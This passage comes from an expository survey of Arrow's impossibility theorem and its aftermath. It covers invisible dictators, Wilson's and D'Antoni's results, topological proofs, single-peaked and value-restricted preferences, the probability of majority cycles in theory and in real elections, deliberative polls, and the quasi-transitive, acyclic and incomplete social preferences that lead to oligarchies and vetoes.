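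Kirman and Sondermann called this an "invisible dictator". They also considered a population that forms a continuum, in which no individual has any weight. If this population is divided into a million equal parts, exactly one part is decisive and can overrule all the rest. The same is true however small the parts are. The rule has no dictator in Arrow's sense, but it hardly seems an improvement on dictatorship.

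Such a rule is also hard to write down. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* reports that, given the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set has a non-principal ultrafilter. Those axioms do not imply that claim, so proving Fishburn's theorem requires a further assumption. H. Reiju Mihara proved that Fishburn's result also fails for voting methods that a computer could carry out, a finding that *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) discusses. In *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, Mihara did find a concrete rule, but working out its results requires an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer program can.

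### Without Weak Pareto

Weak Pareto appears in both stages of the general proof, which might suggest that giving it up would open the way to attractive rules. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that it does not. He replaced it with a much weaker requirement: for any x and y, there is at least one profile at which society ranks x at least as high as y. With a finite population, at least three alternatives and Arrow's conditions of Unrestricted Domain, Social Ordering and Independence, only three kinds of rule remain:

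- a dictatorship
- an inverse dictatorship, in which society prefers y to x whenever one particular person prefers x to y
- a rule under which society is always indifferent between all alternatives

Part of Wilson's result follows directly from Arrow's theorem. If a rule reverses every unanimous preference, society prefers y to x whenever everyone prefers x to y. Reversing each of the rule's social orderings then gives a new rule that satisfies Weak Pareto and still satisfies Independence. By Arrow's theorem, the new rule has a dictator, who is an inverse dictator under the original rule. The harder part is showing that a rule meeting Wilson's conditions must follow every unanimous preference, reverse every one, or always produce a tie.

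A fixed social ranking such as x above y above z is not on the list. It fails Wilson's requirement because society never ranks z at least as high as x. Of the rules on the list, Weak Pareto excludes only inverse dictatorship and permanent indifference. Neither is a serious candidate for a democratic rule, so the impossibility in Arrow's theorem comes mainly from the other conditions.

### Finding the profile that produces a cycle

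Most proofs show that a rule satisfying the other conditions must have a dictator. They don't identify a profile at which a particular non-dictatorial rule fails, as Condorcet's example does for majority voting. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni 2024) gives a procedure for finding such a profile.

D'Antoni assumes strict preferences and describes an ordering of x, y and z by the answers to three questions: whether x is better than y, whether y is better than z, and whether z is better than x. Six of the eight possible sets of answers describe orderings, and the other two, three yeses and three noes, describe cycles. By Independence, society's answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question. He shows that, given Weak Pareto and the absence of cycles, the rule must treat all three questions alike and reverse its answer whenever everyone reverses theirs.

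With three people, there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways to assign a strict social ordering to each of the 216 strict profiles. Only eight pairwise rules meet the requirements above. Three are dictatorships, one is majority rule, and one is a "minority rule" that adopts the preference of the person who is outvoted. Each of the remaining three reverses one particular person's preference unless everybody agrees.

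Condorcet's profile produces a cycle under both majority and minority rule. For the rule that contradicts person 1, a different profile does it:

- Person 1: z, y, x
- Person 2: y, z, x
- Person 3: z, x, y

Person 1 prefers y to x and z to y, and somebody disagrees on each pair, so society prefers x to y and y to z. But all three people prefer z to x, so society does too.

The number of rules to check rises to 128 with four people and 32,768 with five, so D'Antoni also gives a method that works for any larger number. Call a group *winning* if it gets its way when everyone else opposes it, and find a winning group that contains no smaller one. If it has two or more members, divide it into G₁ and G₂ and consider this profile:

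- Members of G₁: x, y, z
- Members of G₂: z, x, y
- Everyone else: y, z, x

The winning group makes society prefer x to y. G₂ cannot win alone, so the others defeat it and society prefers y to z. G₁ cannot win alone either, so society prefers z to x. The general proof uses essentially the same profile to shrink a decisive group. If the winning group has only one member, who is not a dictator, some other winning group excludes that person, and D'Antoni combines the two groups to get a cycle, as shown for three people.

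Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend the method to preferences with ties. They also prove that any rule satisfying Arrow's conditions other than Social Ordering produces, at some profile, a cycle through *all* the alternatives. They say that such a cycle makes it impossible to identify a first-ranked alternative. This is true if every link is a strict preference, but their definition requires only one to be strict. Suppose society prefers x to y when everyone does and is otherwise indifferent. At the last profile in Arrow's 1950 proof, this rule gives x P y, y I z and z I x, which counts as a cycle through all three alternatives even though society prefers nothing to x.

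Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, looks at one profile at a time. He calls a profile dictatorial if society's ordering is the same as some person's, and nobody with a different ordering could change society's ordering by acting alone. For strict preferences, he proves that if a rule satisfies Weak Pareto and Independence, every profile is dictatorial, and that if every profile is dictatorial, the same person is the dictator in all of them.

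A two-person example shows how a rule can violate Arrow's conditions when society's ordering matches neither person's. Suppose society ranks x, y, z while person 1 has y, x, z and person 2 has x, z, y. Now suppose person 1's ordering changes to y, z, x and person 2's to z, x, y. Neither has changed their ranking of x and y, or of y and z, so by Independence society still prefers x to y and y to z, and therefore x to z. But both people now prefer z to x, so the rule violates Weak Pareto.

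Bonifacio's approach also helps explain the invisible dictators. With finitely many alternatives, his argument that every profile is dictatorial works even for an infinite population, so at each profile somebody's ordering matches society's. But the step from there to a single dictator fails, because it need not be the same person at every profile.

### Topological proofs

In 1993 Yuliy Baryshnikov proved Arrow's theorem using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies properties such as how a shape wraps around a hole. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol replace his advanced tools with an elementary counting argument in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2022). The journal *Social Choice and Welfare* published their work in 2026.

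Their main proof is for two people with strict preferences over three alternatives. They draw each of the six possible orderings as a triangle whose corners are its three pairwise judgments. For example, the ordering x, y, z has the corners "x over y", "y over z" and "x over z". Two triangles share a side if their orderings differ only in the order of two neighbouring alternatives. The six triangles then form a closed band with two rims. One rim passes through "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", and the other through the three opposite judgments. The three judgments on each rim form a cycle, so no ordering contains all three, and the rim surrounds a hole.

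The profiles of the two people form a larger shape with four rims. The people agree on every judgment in a cycle on two of the rims and disagree on every judgment on the other two. A rule that satisfies Independence maps this shape onto the band, and every triangle has to land on a triangle and not on a hole, so the turns the four rims make around the band, counting direction, must add up to zero. Weak Pareto determines where the two rims of agreement go, and each makes one turn in the same direction. The two rims of disagreement must therefore each make one turn in the opposite direction. This happens only if society sides with person 1 in every disagreement or with person 2 in every disagreement.

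The geometric approach has also settled a question about restricted domains. Baryshnikov and others had conjectured that a domain allows a non-dictatorial rule exactly when its shape is *contractible*, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol found a counterexample with two right-wing parties, one left-wing party, and two voters who never rank the left-wing party in the middle. One voter decides which right-wing party ranks higher, and the other decides whether the left-wing party ranks above or below both. The result is always an ordering and neither voter is a dictator, but the domain is not contractible.

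Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, treat the two possible cycles as the same contradiction and glue together the parts of the shape that represent them. The resulting surface, like a Möbius strip, has no consistent distinction between clockwise and anticlockwise. They restate Arrow's theorem as the claim that no rule satisfying Weak Pareto, Independence and Non-Dictatorship can avoid such a surface, and they call this a reformulation, not an independent proof. Since they assign a rule such a surface exactly when it produces a cycle at some profile, the restatement illustrates the contradiction without giving a new reason for it.

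## Restricting the preferences people may have

Arrow thought that the only condition he could relax was unrestricted domain, which requires the rule to work for every possible profile of individual orderings. He still rejected comparisons of utility between people, and he kept the demand for a transitive social ordering, though he admitted that it was open to dispute. If people's orderings resemble each other in some way, the profiles that cause problems may never arise.

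### Self-interest is not enough

The obvious restriction for an economist is to assume that people are self-interested. Arrow shows that this rules out little, using an example in which two people divide ten units of each of two goods.

| Division | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of good 1, 1 of good 2 | 5 of good 1, 9 of good 2 |
| 2 | 4 of good 1, 2 of good 2 | 6 of good 1, 8 of good 2 |
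| 3 | 3 of good 1, 3 of good 2 | 7 of good 1, 7 of good 2 |

Either person could still rank these divisions in any order, so the impossibility remains.

Arrow's impossibility does not arise in a world with one commodity and selfish people. Each person can only rank states by their own share, from largest to smallest, so there is only one possible profile. The independence condition limits how the social ordering can differ between profiles, so it is satisfied automatically when there is only one. Arrow's example of an acceptable rule ranks states by total output and breaks ties by any fixed ordering of the distributions. No one is a dictator under this rule, because society can prefer a change that makes any given person worse off, such as one that raises total output from 8 to 10 but cuts that person's share from 4 to 1.

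Majority voting still fails in this world. Suppose three selfish people are dividing six units:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When persons 1 and 2 of three people prefer x to z, persons 1 and 3 prefer z to y, and persons 2 and 3 prefer y to x, majority voting produces a cycle. Knowing everyone's preferences in advance removes Arrow's problem, but this cycle, which is Condorcet's problem, remains.

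Arrow warned against drawing lessons from the one-commodity case. With several goods, "total output" has no meaning without a price for each good, and the right prices usually depend on how income is distributed. He concluded that people's values must include social and ethical norms that self-interested behaviour in markets cannot realise, and that these norms must be "sufficiently similar" from person to person.

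The impossibility may remain even if people have identical values. If they all accept the Pareto criterion and agree on how to distribute welfare, they in effect share a Bergson social welfare function, and Arrow applied his theorem to such functions too.

### Single-peaked preferences

Duncan Black described a more useful kind of similarity in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with three bears who must agree on how hot to make their porridge:

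- Papa: hot, warm, cold
- Mama: cold, warm, hot
- Baby: warm, hot, cold

These preferences are single-peaked along a line from cold to hot, since each bear likes the options less the further they are from its favourite. Everyone's preferences must be single-peaked along the same line, but people can have different favourites. Papa and Mama, for example, have opposite rankings. Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, and Papa and Baby prefer both warm and hot to cold, so the majority's ordering is warm, hot, cold.

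Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and their profile is single-peaked, the majority preference is an ordering. Its top alternative is the favourite of the *median voter*, who has as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other.

The proof is short if nobody is indifferent between any two options. The median voter prefers their favourite, m, to any option to its right, and so does everyone whose favourite is further left. Together they are a majority. The same argument works for options to the left, so m beats every other option. If m is removed, the remaining options still lie on a line along which everyone's preferences are single-peaked, so the new median favourite beats all the others. Repeating this puts every option in order. Majority voting therefore meets Arrow's other conditions when preferences are single-peaked, provided that no one person's favourite wins at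 every profile.

Economists usually also assume that people prefer a mixture of two bundles to the worse of the two. Under that assumption, preferences in Arrow's two-good table would be single-peaked, because division 2 is exactly halfway between the others and neither person would rank it last. Adding a third good removes this restriction. Suppose there are three units of each good, and person 1 gets one unit of each plus an extra unit of one of them, while person 2 gets the rest. The three possible divisions differ only in which good person 1 gets extra. Each person can value the three goods in any order, and so can rank the divisions in any order.

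With an even number of voters, ties cause trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two voters whose preferences are single-peaked along the line B, C, A:

- Voter 1: C, A, B
- Voter 2: B, C, A

One voter ranks B first, C second and A third, and another ranks C first, A second and B third. They disagree about A and B, and about B and C, so majority voting treats both pairs as ties. Transitivity then requires a tie between A and C, but both voters prefer C to A. The same profile, with the alternatives renamed, completes Arrow's 1950 proof.

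One repair is the "phantom" voter that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980, an imaginary voter whose ordering is single-peaked along the same line and never changes, such as C, B, A. With this third voter, the majority's ordering is C, B, A. Weak Pareto still holds because the real voters outnumber the phantom, and Independence holds because the phantom's ordering is the same at every profile. Voter 1 loses on A against B, and voter 2 loses on B against C, so neither is a dictator. However, somebody has to choose the phantom's ordering, which then breaks every tie between the same two options in the same direction.

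### Value restriction

Single-peakedness is a stronger condition than majority voting requires. In 1966 Amartya Sen published a weaker one, *value restriction*. Among any three alternatives, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last. People who are indifferent between all three do not count. Single-peaked preferences satisfy this condition because nobody ranks the middle option on the line last. Preferences over three parties also satisfy it if one is a party that everyone either loves or hates, since nobody ranks that party in the middle.

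Value restriction prevents majority cycles because any two majorities share a member. Suppose that an odd number of people have strict rankings, and that majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Somebody belongs to both the majority for x over y and the majority for y over z, and therefore ranks them x, y, z. For the same reason, somebody has the ranking y, z, x and somebody has z, x, y. Across these three rankings, each alternative comes first once, second once and last once, which value restriction forbids.

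For strict rankings, no limit on which rankings people may hold would guarantee an ordering if it were weaker than value restriction. Any set of rankings that violates value restriction contains three that produce a Condorcet cycle under majority rule when three voters hold one each. Value restriction is a severe limit, since with four alternatives it allows at most nine of the 24 strict rankings. Single-peakedness along a given line allows eight.

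### More than one dimension

Single-peakedness is plausible when people care about one thing, such as temperature or cost. It rarely holds when options differ in two or more ways. Suppose a council of three must choose one of three budgets. Budget A spends nothing, budget B spends 4 million on parks and nothing on roads, and budget C spends 2 million on parks and 3 million on roads. Each councillor has an ideal budget and prefers whichever option is closer to it on a graph with spending on parks on one axis and spending on roads on the other.

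| Councillor | Ideal for parks | Ideal for roads | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 4 million | 1 million | B, C, A |
| 3 | 1 million | 3 million | C, A, B |

The result is a Condorcet cycle. Every budget is somebody's last choice, so no line makes all three rankings single-peaked.

The council could vote on parks and roads separately. Preferences on each are single-peaked, and the median is 1 million for each. But councillors 2 and 3 would both rather spend 2 million on parks and 1.5 million on roads, so a majority would overturn the result. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that this is normal for voters of this kind. Unless their ideal points happen to balance around a central point, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other.

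### How often majorities would cycle by chance

One profile where a rule fails is enough for Arrow's theorem, and such profiles might be rare. When three voters strictly rank three alternatives, a majority cycle in one direction requires each voter to have a different one of Condorcet's three rankings. There are six ways to assign those rankings, and six more for the cycle in the opposite direction, so 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

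Majority cycles are more common in large electorates. If every ranking of three candidates is equally likely, the share of profiles without a cycle approaches (3/2π) arccos(−1/3), or about 91.2%, as the number of voters grows, so majorities cycle in about 8.8% of profiles. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, credit this calculation to Guilbaud in 1952. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, found that the gap between the probability of a Condorcet winner and its limit shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters.

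Guilbaud's figure applies only to majority voting. Another rule that satisfies Independence might fail much less often. With n voters and three alternatives there are 6ⁿ strict profiles, and Arrow's theorem implies only that a non-dictatorial rule fails at one or more of them. For 100 voters, a single profile is less than one in 10⁷⁷ of the total. If some rule failed that rarely, the theorem would hardly matter in practice.

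Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, proved that no reasonable rule does. He assumed that voters choose strict rankings of k alternatives independently, with every ranking equally likely. Then for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any number of voters, the social preference is intransitive with probability at least δ if the rule meets three conditions:

- It satisfies Independence.
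- It differs from every dictatorship (and every inverse dictatorship) with probability greater than k²ε.
- For every pair of alternatives a and b, it ranks a above b with probability at least k²ε.

The last condition excludes rules that nearly always rank the same candidate first, because such a rule can avoid cycles without being close to a dictatorship.

The value of δ does not depend on the number of voters, so adding voters cannot make failures vanish. Mossel obtained δ = exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C. When ε is 0.1, this is exp(−C × 10²¹), a probability far too small to matter in any election. *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) improved δ to a constant times ε³.

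Mossel's proof builds on Barberà's idea of a pivotal voter. Suppose one voter has a reasonable chance of deciding the ranking of a and b, and another has a reasonable chance of deciding the ranking of b and c. Sometimes both will be pivotal at once, and then some combination of their rankings produces a cycle. If no voter has much influence, the rule behaves like a count of votes, which cycles with a probability that does not shrink to zero. If one voter has a large influence on at least two pairs, either cycles are reasonably likely or the rule is close to a dictatorship.

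Mossel also reports that majority voting has the lowest probability of a cycle among rules that give no voter much influence and each alternative an even chance against every other. In a large electorate, therefore, none of these rules can bring that probability noticeably below Guilbaud's 8.8%.

All of these results assume that voters choose independently. Koehler and Mossel used a model from physics to study voters who influence one another. Each voter is still equally likely to have any ranking, but a profile becomes less likely the more its voters disagree. A number β measures the strength of this effect, with β = 0 for independent voters. In a large electorate with three candidates, the probability of a majority cycle falls from 8.8% at β = 0 to 3.9% at β = 1/2, and reaches zero at β = 3/4. Below 3/4, a version of Mossel's theorem still holds, so a mild tendency to agree does not avoid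 the impossibility. A stronger tendency does, because above 3/4 majority cycles become exponentially rare as the number of voters grows.

### Cycles in real elections

A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a pairwise majority vote. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for one in nearly 2,000 elections in which voters ranked the candidates:

| Elections | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
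|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia, state and mayoral | 328 | 0 |

That is 16 elections out of 1,936, or less than 1%. Some of the 16 involve ties, not cycles. But the count misses cycles among losing candidates, since an election can have a Condorcet winner without a transitive majority preference, as *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) notes.

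Both American exceptions were cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Worlobah won the seat under the city's instant-runoff system. If eight voters had ranked Arab just above Worlobah instead of just below, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

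Condorcet winners are less common in other kinds of group decision. Only 73.6% of the 22,309 online polls that Todd and Volić examined had one. Many of these polls are small, which makes ties more common. The figures in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) make it possible to separate ties from cycles. In its collection, which includes sports results as well as votes, 86% of "elections" had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that tied with some rivals but lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least one other, which requires a cycle. For rankings of cities, the corresponding figures were 37%, 28% and 35%.

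Majority cycles therefore seem to be rare in public elections, but that is weak evidence about the problem Arrow started with. Welfare economists have to rank distributions of goods, and majority voting over how to divide six units among three selfish people produces a cycle even though none of their preferences are unusual.

### Whether discussion makes preferences more similar

If cycles are rare because people see an issue in similar terms, discussion might make cycles even rarer. List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from nine Deliberative Polls on thirteen issues. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in moderated small groups and question experts, then answer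 the original interview questions again.

The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. A share of 1 would meet Black's condition. With strict rankings, the share is always at least 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. On average the share rose by 0.101, but the results depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

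| Prior attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Six on Texas electricity policy, one on sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | Three on the goals of Texas electricity policy | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The high-attention issues all had three options, so their shares could not rise as much. List and colleagues found the same pattern after roughly correcting for this.

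The share rose most, from 0.515 to 0.803, on sharing tax revenue, where the four options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. The goals for electricity policy had no such order. In one list, participants ranked low cost, environmental quality, adequate supply, meeting basic needs and avoiding outages. The share for that list rose only from 0.243 to 0.330, so after a weekend of discussion about two-thirds of the participants still did not fit the best available line.

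List and colleagues explain the increases by "meta-agreement", or agreement on what the disagreement is about. People discussing energy might come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They might then place coal at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between, and rank the options by distance from their favourite. All three steps have to succeed, and people who agree on the trade-off can still disagree about where gas belongs.

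Two findings support this explanation. First, a measure of agreement about first choices fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so participants did not simply converge on the same favourite. Second, learning seems to have mattered. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge, the share rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among those who knew less. On the high-attention issues, the share fell by 0.106 in the less knowledgeable group.

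An experiment within the New Haven poll helps rule out other causes. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In both groups, most or all of the increase on the tax revenue issue came during the period that included the group's discussion of it.

The study provides less direct evidence about cycles. All thirteen issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussions began, so there was no cycle at the top for deliberation to remove. Deliberation did change the winner in eight cases.

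## Asking for less than a full social ordering

People's preferences may not be similar enough for majority voting to work, so another response to Arrow's theorem is to relax Social Ordering, which requires social preferences to be transitive and to cover every pair of alternatives at every profile. Arrow's first defence of this condition was that social choices should "reflect rational choice-making".

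### Buchanan's objection and Arrow's reply

The economist James Buchanan attacked this defence in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954). He thought Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to society, which is not a person and need not have ordered preferences. He wrote that voting and markets grew out of a philosophy of individualism that "presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017). In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock later argued that a group can be rational or irrational only if society is a kind of organism with aims of its own.

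In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason for requiring transitivity, which is that it makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. This reason does not require a society to resemble a person, so someone who agrees with Buchanan can still object if the outcome depends on who drew up the agenda.

Arrow did not develop the idea, but Charles Plott did in 1973, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose a group divides the alternatives into smaller sets, which may overlap. It chooses from each set, then chooses again from among the winners. A method of choice is *path independent* if the result is the same however the group divides the alternatives. Majority voting fails this test at Condorcet's profile, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A:

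- If the group starts with {A, B} and {B, C}, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final.
- If it starts with {A, C} and {B, C}, the winners are C and B, and B wins the final.

Plott found that path independence does not require full transitivity. A complete and *quasi-transitive* social preference is enough, meaning that strict preference is transitive but indifference may not be. For example, someone might not taste the difference between one and two grains of sugar in their coffee, or between two and three, and so on, yet easily tell one grain from a thousand.

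To see why this is enough, suppose society chooses every alternative that is unbeaten, meaning that society prefers nothing else in the set to it. An alternative that is unbeaten in the full set survives both rounds. Suppose x also survives both rounds, but society prefers y to x. Then y must have lost in the first round, or it would have eliminated x in the final. At least one of the alternatives that beat y in that round, z, was itself unbeaten and reached the final. Society prefers z to y and y to x, so it prefers z to x, and z would have eliminated x in the final, which contradicts the assumption that x survived. This argument does not require indifference to be transitive.

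### Sen's rule

In 1969 Amartya Sen showed that a rule can be quasi-transitive and meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Under his rule, society prefers x to y if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. Society is indifferent if this condition holds in neither direction. When no individual is indifferent between x and y, society prefers x to y only if everyone does.

Suppose two people have these orderings:

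- Person 1: x, y, z
- Person 2: y, z, x

The two people disagree about x and y, and about x and z, so society is indifferent in both cases. They both prefer y to z, so society does too. This social preference is not an ordering, because z is at least as good as x and x is at least as good as y, but z is worse than y. Strict preference is still transitive at every profile, because if nobody objects to ranking x above y or y above z, nobody objects to ranking x above z. Society can choose x or y, but not z.

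Sen's rule is what he called a *social decision function*, a rule whose social preference need not be transitive but leaves a best alternative in every finite set. It ranks one alternative above another when the Pareto criterion does, and treats every other pair as a tie. Sen acknowledged that few people would find this rule attractive. If a million people prefer x to y and one person prefers y to x, the result is a tie. When three selfish people divide six units, every division ties with every other, even one that gives all six units to one person.

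### Gibbard's oligarchies

Allan Gibbard proved at about the same time that there was no much better rule to find. The philosopher Frederic Schick had proposed to escape Arrow's theorem by denying that rational social indifference must be transitive. Gibbard's reply, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, reached print only in 2014. He showed that if a rule is complete and quasi-transitive and meets Arrow's conditions of Unrestricted Domain, Weak Pareto and Independence, it must be a *liberum veto oligarchy*. The name comes from the old Polish parliament, where a single deputy could block legislation. Under such a rule there is one group, the oligarchs, with two powers:

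- If all the oligarchs prefer x to y, so does society.
- If any oligarch prefers x to y, society does not prefer y to x.

Society is therefore indifferent between two alternatives when two oligarchs disagree about them. An oligarchy can have a single member, which makes it a dictatorship, or it can include everyone, as it does under Sen's rule.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a short proof. The first stage of the general proof of Arrow's theorem, which extends a group's power from one pair to all pairs, needs only strict preference to be transitive, so it still holds. Let G be the smallest decisive group. If it has one member, that person is a dictator. If it has more, choose any member, i, and suppose that i prefers x to y. Unrestricted Domain allows this profile, with a third alternative w:

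- Person i: x, w, y
- The rest of G: x and y above w, in any order
- Everyone else: w above y, with x anywhere

All of G prefers x to w, so society does too. If society also preferred y to x, it would prefer y to w. But the rest of G prefers y to w and everyone else prefers w to y, so the rest of G would be semi-decisive for that pair, and therefore decisive for every pair. This contradicts the assumption that G is the smallest decisive group. So society cannot prefer y to x, however the others rank them, and person i has a veto.

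If a rule must also treat everyone alike, every person is an oligarch. Weymark uses this to derive a result Sen published in 1970, that his rule is the only quasi-transitive rule that treats everyone alike, meets Unrestricted Domain and Independence, and ranks x above y whenever somebody prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x.

A smaller oligarchy can rank more pairs of alternatives, but it ignores more people. If each oligarch ranks alternatives at random, three oligarchs will agree on one pair in four and ten will agree on one pair in 512, so a society with a large oligarchy can rarely rank one alternative above another. Allowing intransitive indifference secures path independence without a dictator, but this is a small gain.

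### Acyclic preferences and vetoes

To make choices without path independence, a society needs only an *acyclic* preference, one whose strict part has no cycles. Kretz and Puppe (2025) note in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* that acyclicity is exactly what ensures that every finite set contains an alternative to which nothing else is preferred.

Suppose that with three alternatives, society prefers one to another only if more than two-thirds of the people who are not indifferent between them do. Four people have these orderings:

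- Persons 1 and 2: x, y, z
- Person 3: z, x, y
- Person 4: y, z, x

Of four people, three prefer x to y and three prefer y to z, so society has both preferences. Only two prefer x to z, so that pair is a tie. Society's strict preference is therefore not transitive, but x is the only unbeaten alternative, so society can choose it. However, the choice can now depend on the order in which alternatives are compared. If the group first chooses between x and y, x wins and then ties with z, so z may be chosen. The advantage is that nobody has a veto, because any three people can outvote the fourth.

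The same method works for any number m of alternatives, provided the threshold is more than (m − 1)/m of those with a preference. Fewer than 1/m of these people would then oppose each link in a cycle. A cycle has at most m links, so somebody would have to agree with all of them, and that person's own preferences would form a cycle, which is impossible for an ordering. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, object that the threshold is impractically high for more than a few alternatives. It is above 75% for four and 90% for ten, and any lower threshold that produces more strict preferences allows cycles.

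Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein had shown in 1972 that adding May's positive responsiveness brings back the veto. As Ferejohn and Grether state the result in *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977), any acyclic rule that satisfies Weak Pareto, Independence and positive responsiveness has a "vetoer", a person i such that society ranks x at least as high as y whenever i prefers x to y. The two-thirds rule violates positive responsiveness because one change of mind does not always break a tie. Among nine people, 5–4 and 6–3 splits are both ties.

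Positive responsiveness is easier to accept for two alternatives, where ties are rare when there are many voters, than for three or more. Under the two-thirds rule, ties prevent cycles. Requiring one vote to break any tie removes much of the freedom that acyclicity allowed. Somebody who wants to escape Arrow's theorem by requiring only acyclicity has good reason to reject positive responsiveness.

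Rejecting it does not remove every veto. Holliday and Kelley describe a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about acyclic rules that satisfy Independence, treat all alternatives alike and never let added support hurt an alternative. If the population is divided into no more groups than there are alternatives, at least one group has a veto when its members agree. For example, if 100 people choose among five alternatives and form five groups of 20, at least one group can block any change it unanimously opposes.

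Condorcet's profile shows why ruling out cycles can force a veto. With three people, three alternatives and no vetoes, any two people can outvote the third on any pair. In his profile, two people support each link of the cycle, so society's preference is cyclic. With more alternatives, the cycle has more links, and people can be divided into more groups, each opposing one link. Once there are at least as many alternatives as people, each group can be a single person, so avoiding cycles requires giving somebody a veto.

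Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the rule treats alternatives alike or that added support never hurts. They assumed only acyclicity, Unrestricted Domain, Weak Pareto and Independence. If there are more alternatives than people, somebody can veto at least a certain number of pairs, and the share of pairs that some person can veto approaches 100% as the number of alternatives grows.

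Requiring only acyclicity therefore helps most when a large electorate chooses among a few candidates. A city with four candidates can avoid giving anyone a veto if it accepts ties whenever support falls short of the threshold. Acyclicity helps much less in welfare economics, where the alternatives are complete descriptions of society and far outnumber the people. It also does not avoid Sen's liberal paradox, which assumes only a social decision function.

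### Leaving some alternatives unranked

A society could give up completeness instead of transitivity, leaving some pairs unranked. In the two-person example above, it would prefer y to z and leave x unranked against both. This social preference is transitive. It follows the Pareto criterion, under which one option is at least as good as another only if everyone thinks so.

Weymark proved that a different kind of oligarchy arises if social preferences are transitive but may be incomplete, and Arrow's conditions of Unrestricted Domain, Weak Pareto and Independence hold. Its members again prevail when they agree, but when two of them have opposite preferences between x and y, society leaves the pair unranked instead of declaring a tie. If the rule must also treat everyone alike and rank x above y whenever somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y, the only possible rule is the Pareto criterion.

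Treating two options as tied can have different consequences from leaving them unranked. A society that is indifferent between y and x, and between x and z, might exchange y for x and then x for z, ending up with z even though everybody prefers y. If the pairs are unranked, society has made no judgment that would justify those exchanges. Bossert discusses a condition called *Suzumura consistency*, which rules out such sequences by requiring that if a series of "at least as good as" judgments runs in a circle, every judgment in it is a tie. For complete preferences this is equivalent to transitivity, but incomplete preferences can satisfy it without being transitive.

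The difference disappears if society needs only a list of acceptable choices. Weymark points out that if no individual is indifferent between alternatives, the same oligarchs leave the same alternatives unbeaten whether their disagreements count as ties or gaps. In the example, these are x and y. Leaving pairs unranked gives a more coherent account of what the Pareto criterion can and cannot settle, without settling any more choices.

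Holliday and Kelley show that allowing social preferences to be incomplete does not always avoid a dictator. Suppose the social preference is *negatively transitive*, meaning that whenever society does not prefer x to y and does not prefer y to z, it does not prefer x to z. Such a preference may be neither complete nor transitive, but treating every incomparable pair as tied turns it into an ordering with the same strict preferences. The rule that produces this ordering still satisfies Weak Pareto and Independence, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator, who is also a dictator under the original rule. Their proposal, the advantage-standard model, weakens Independence as well.

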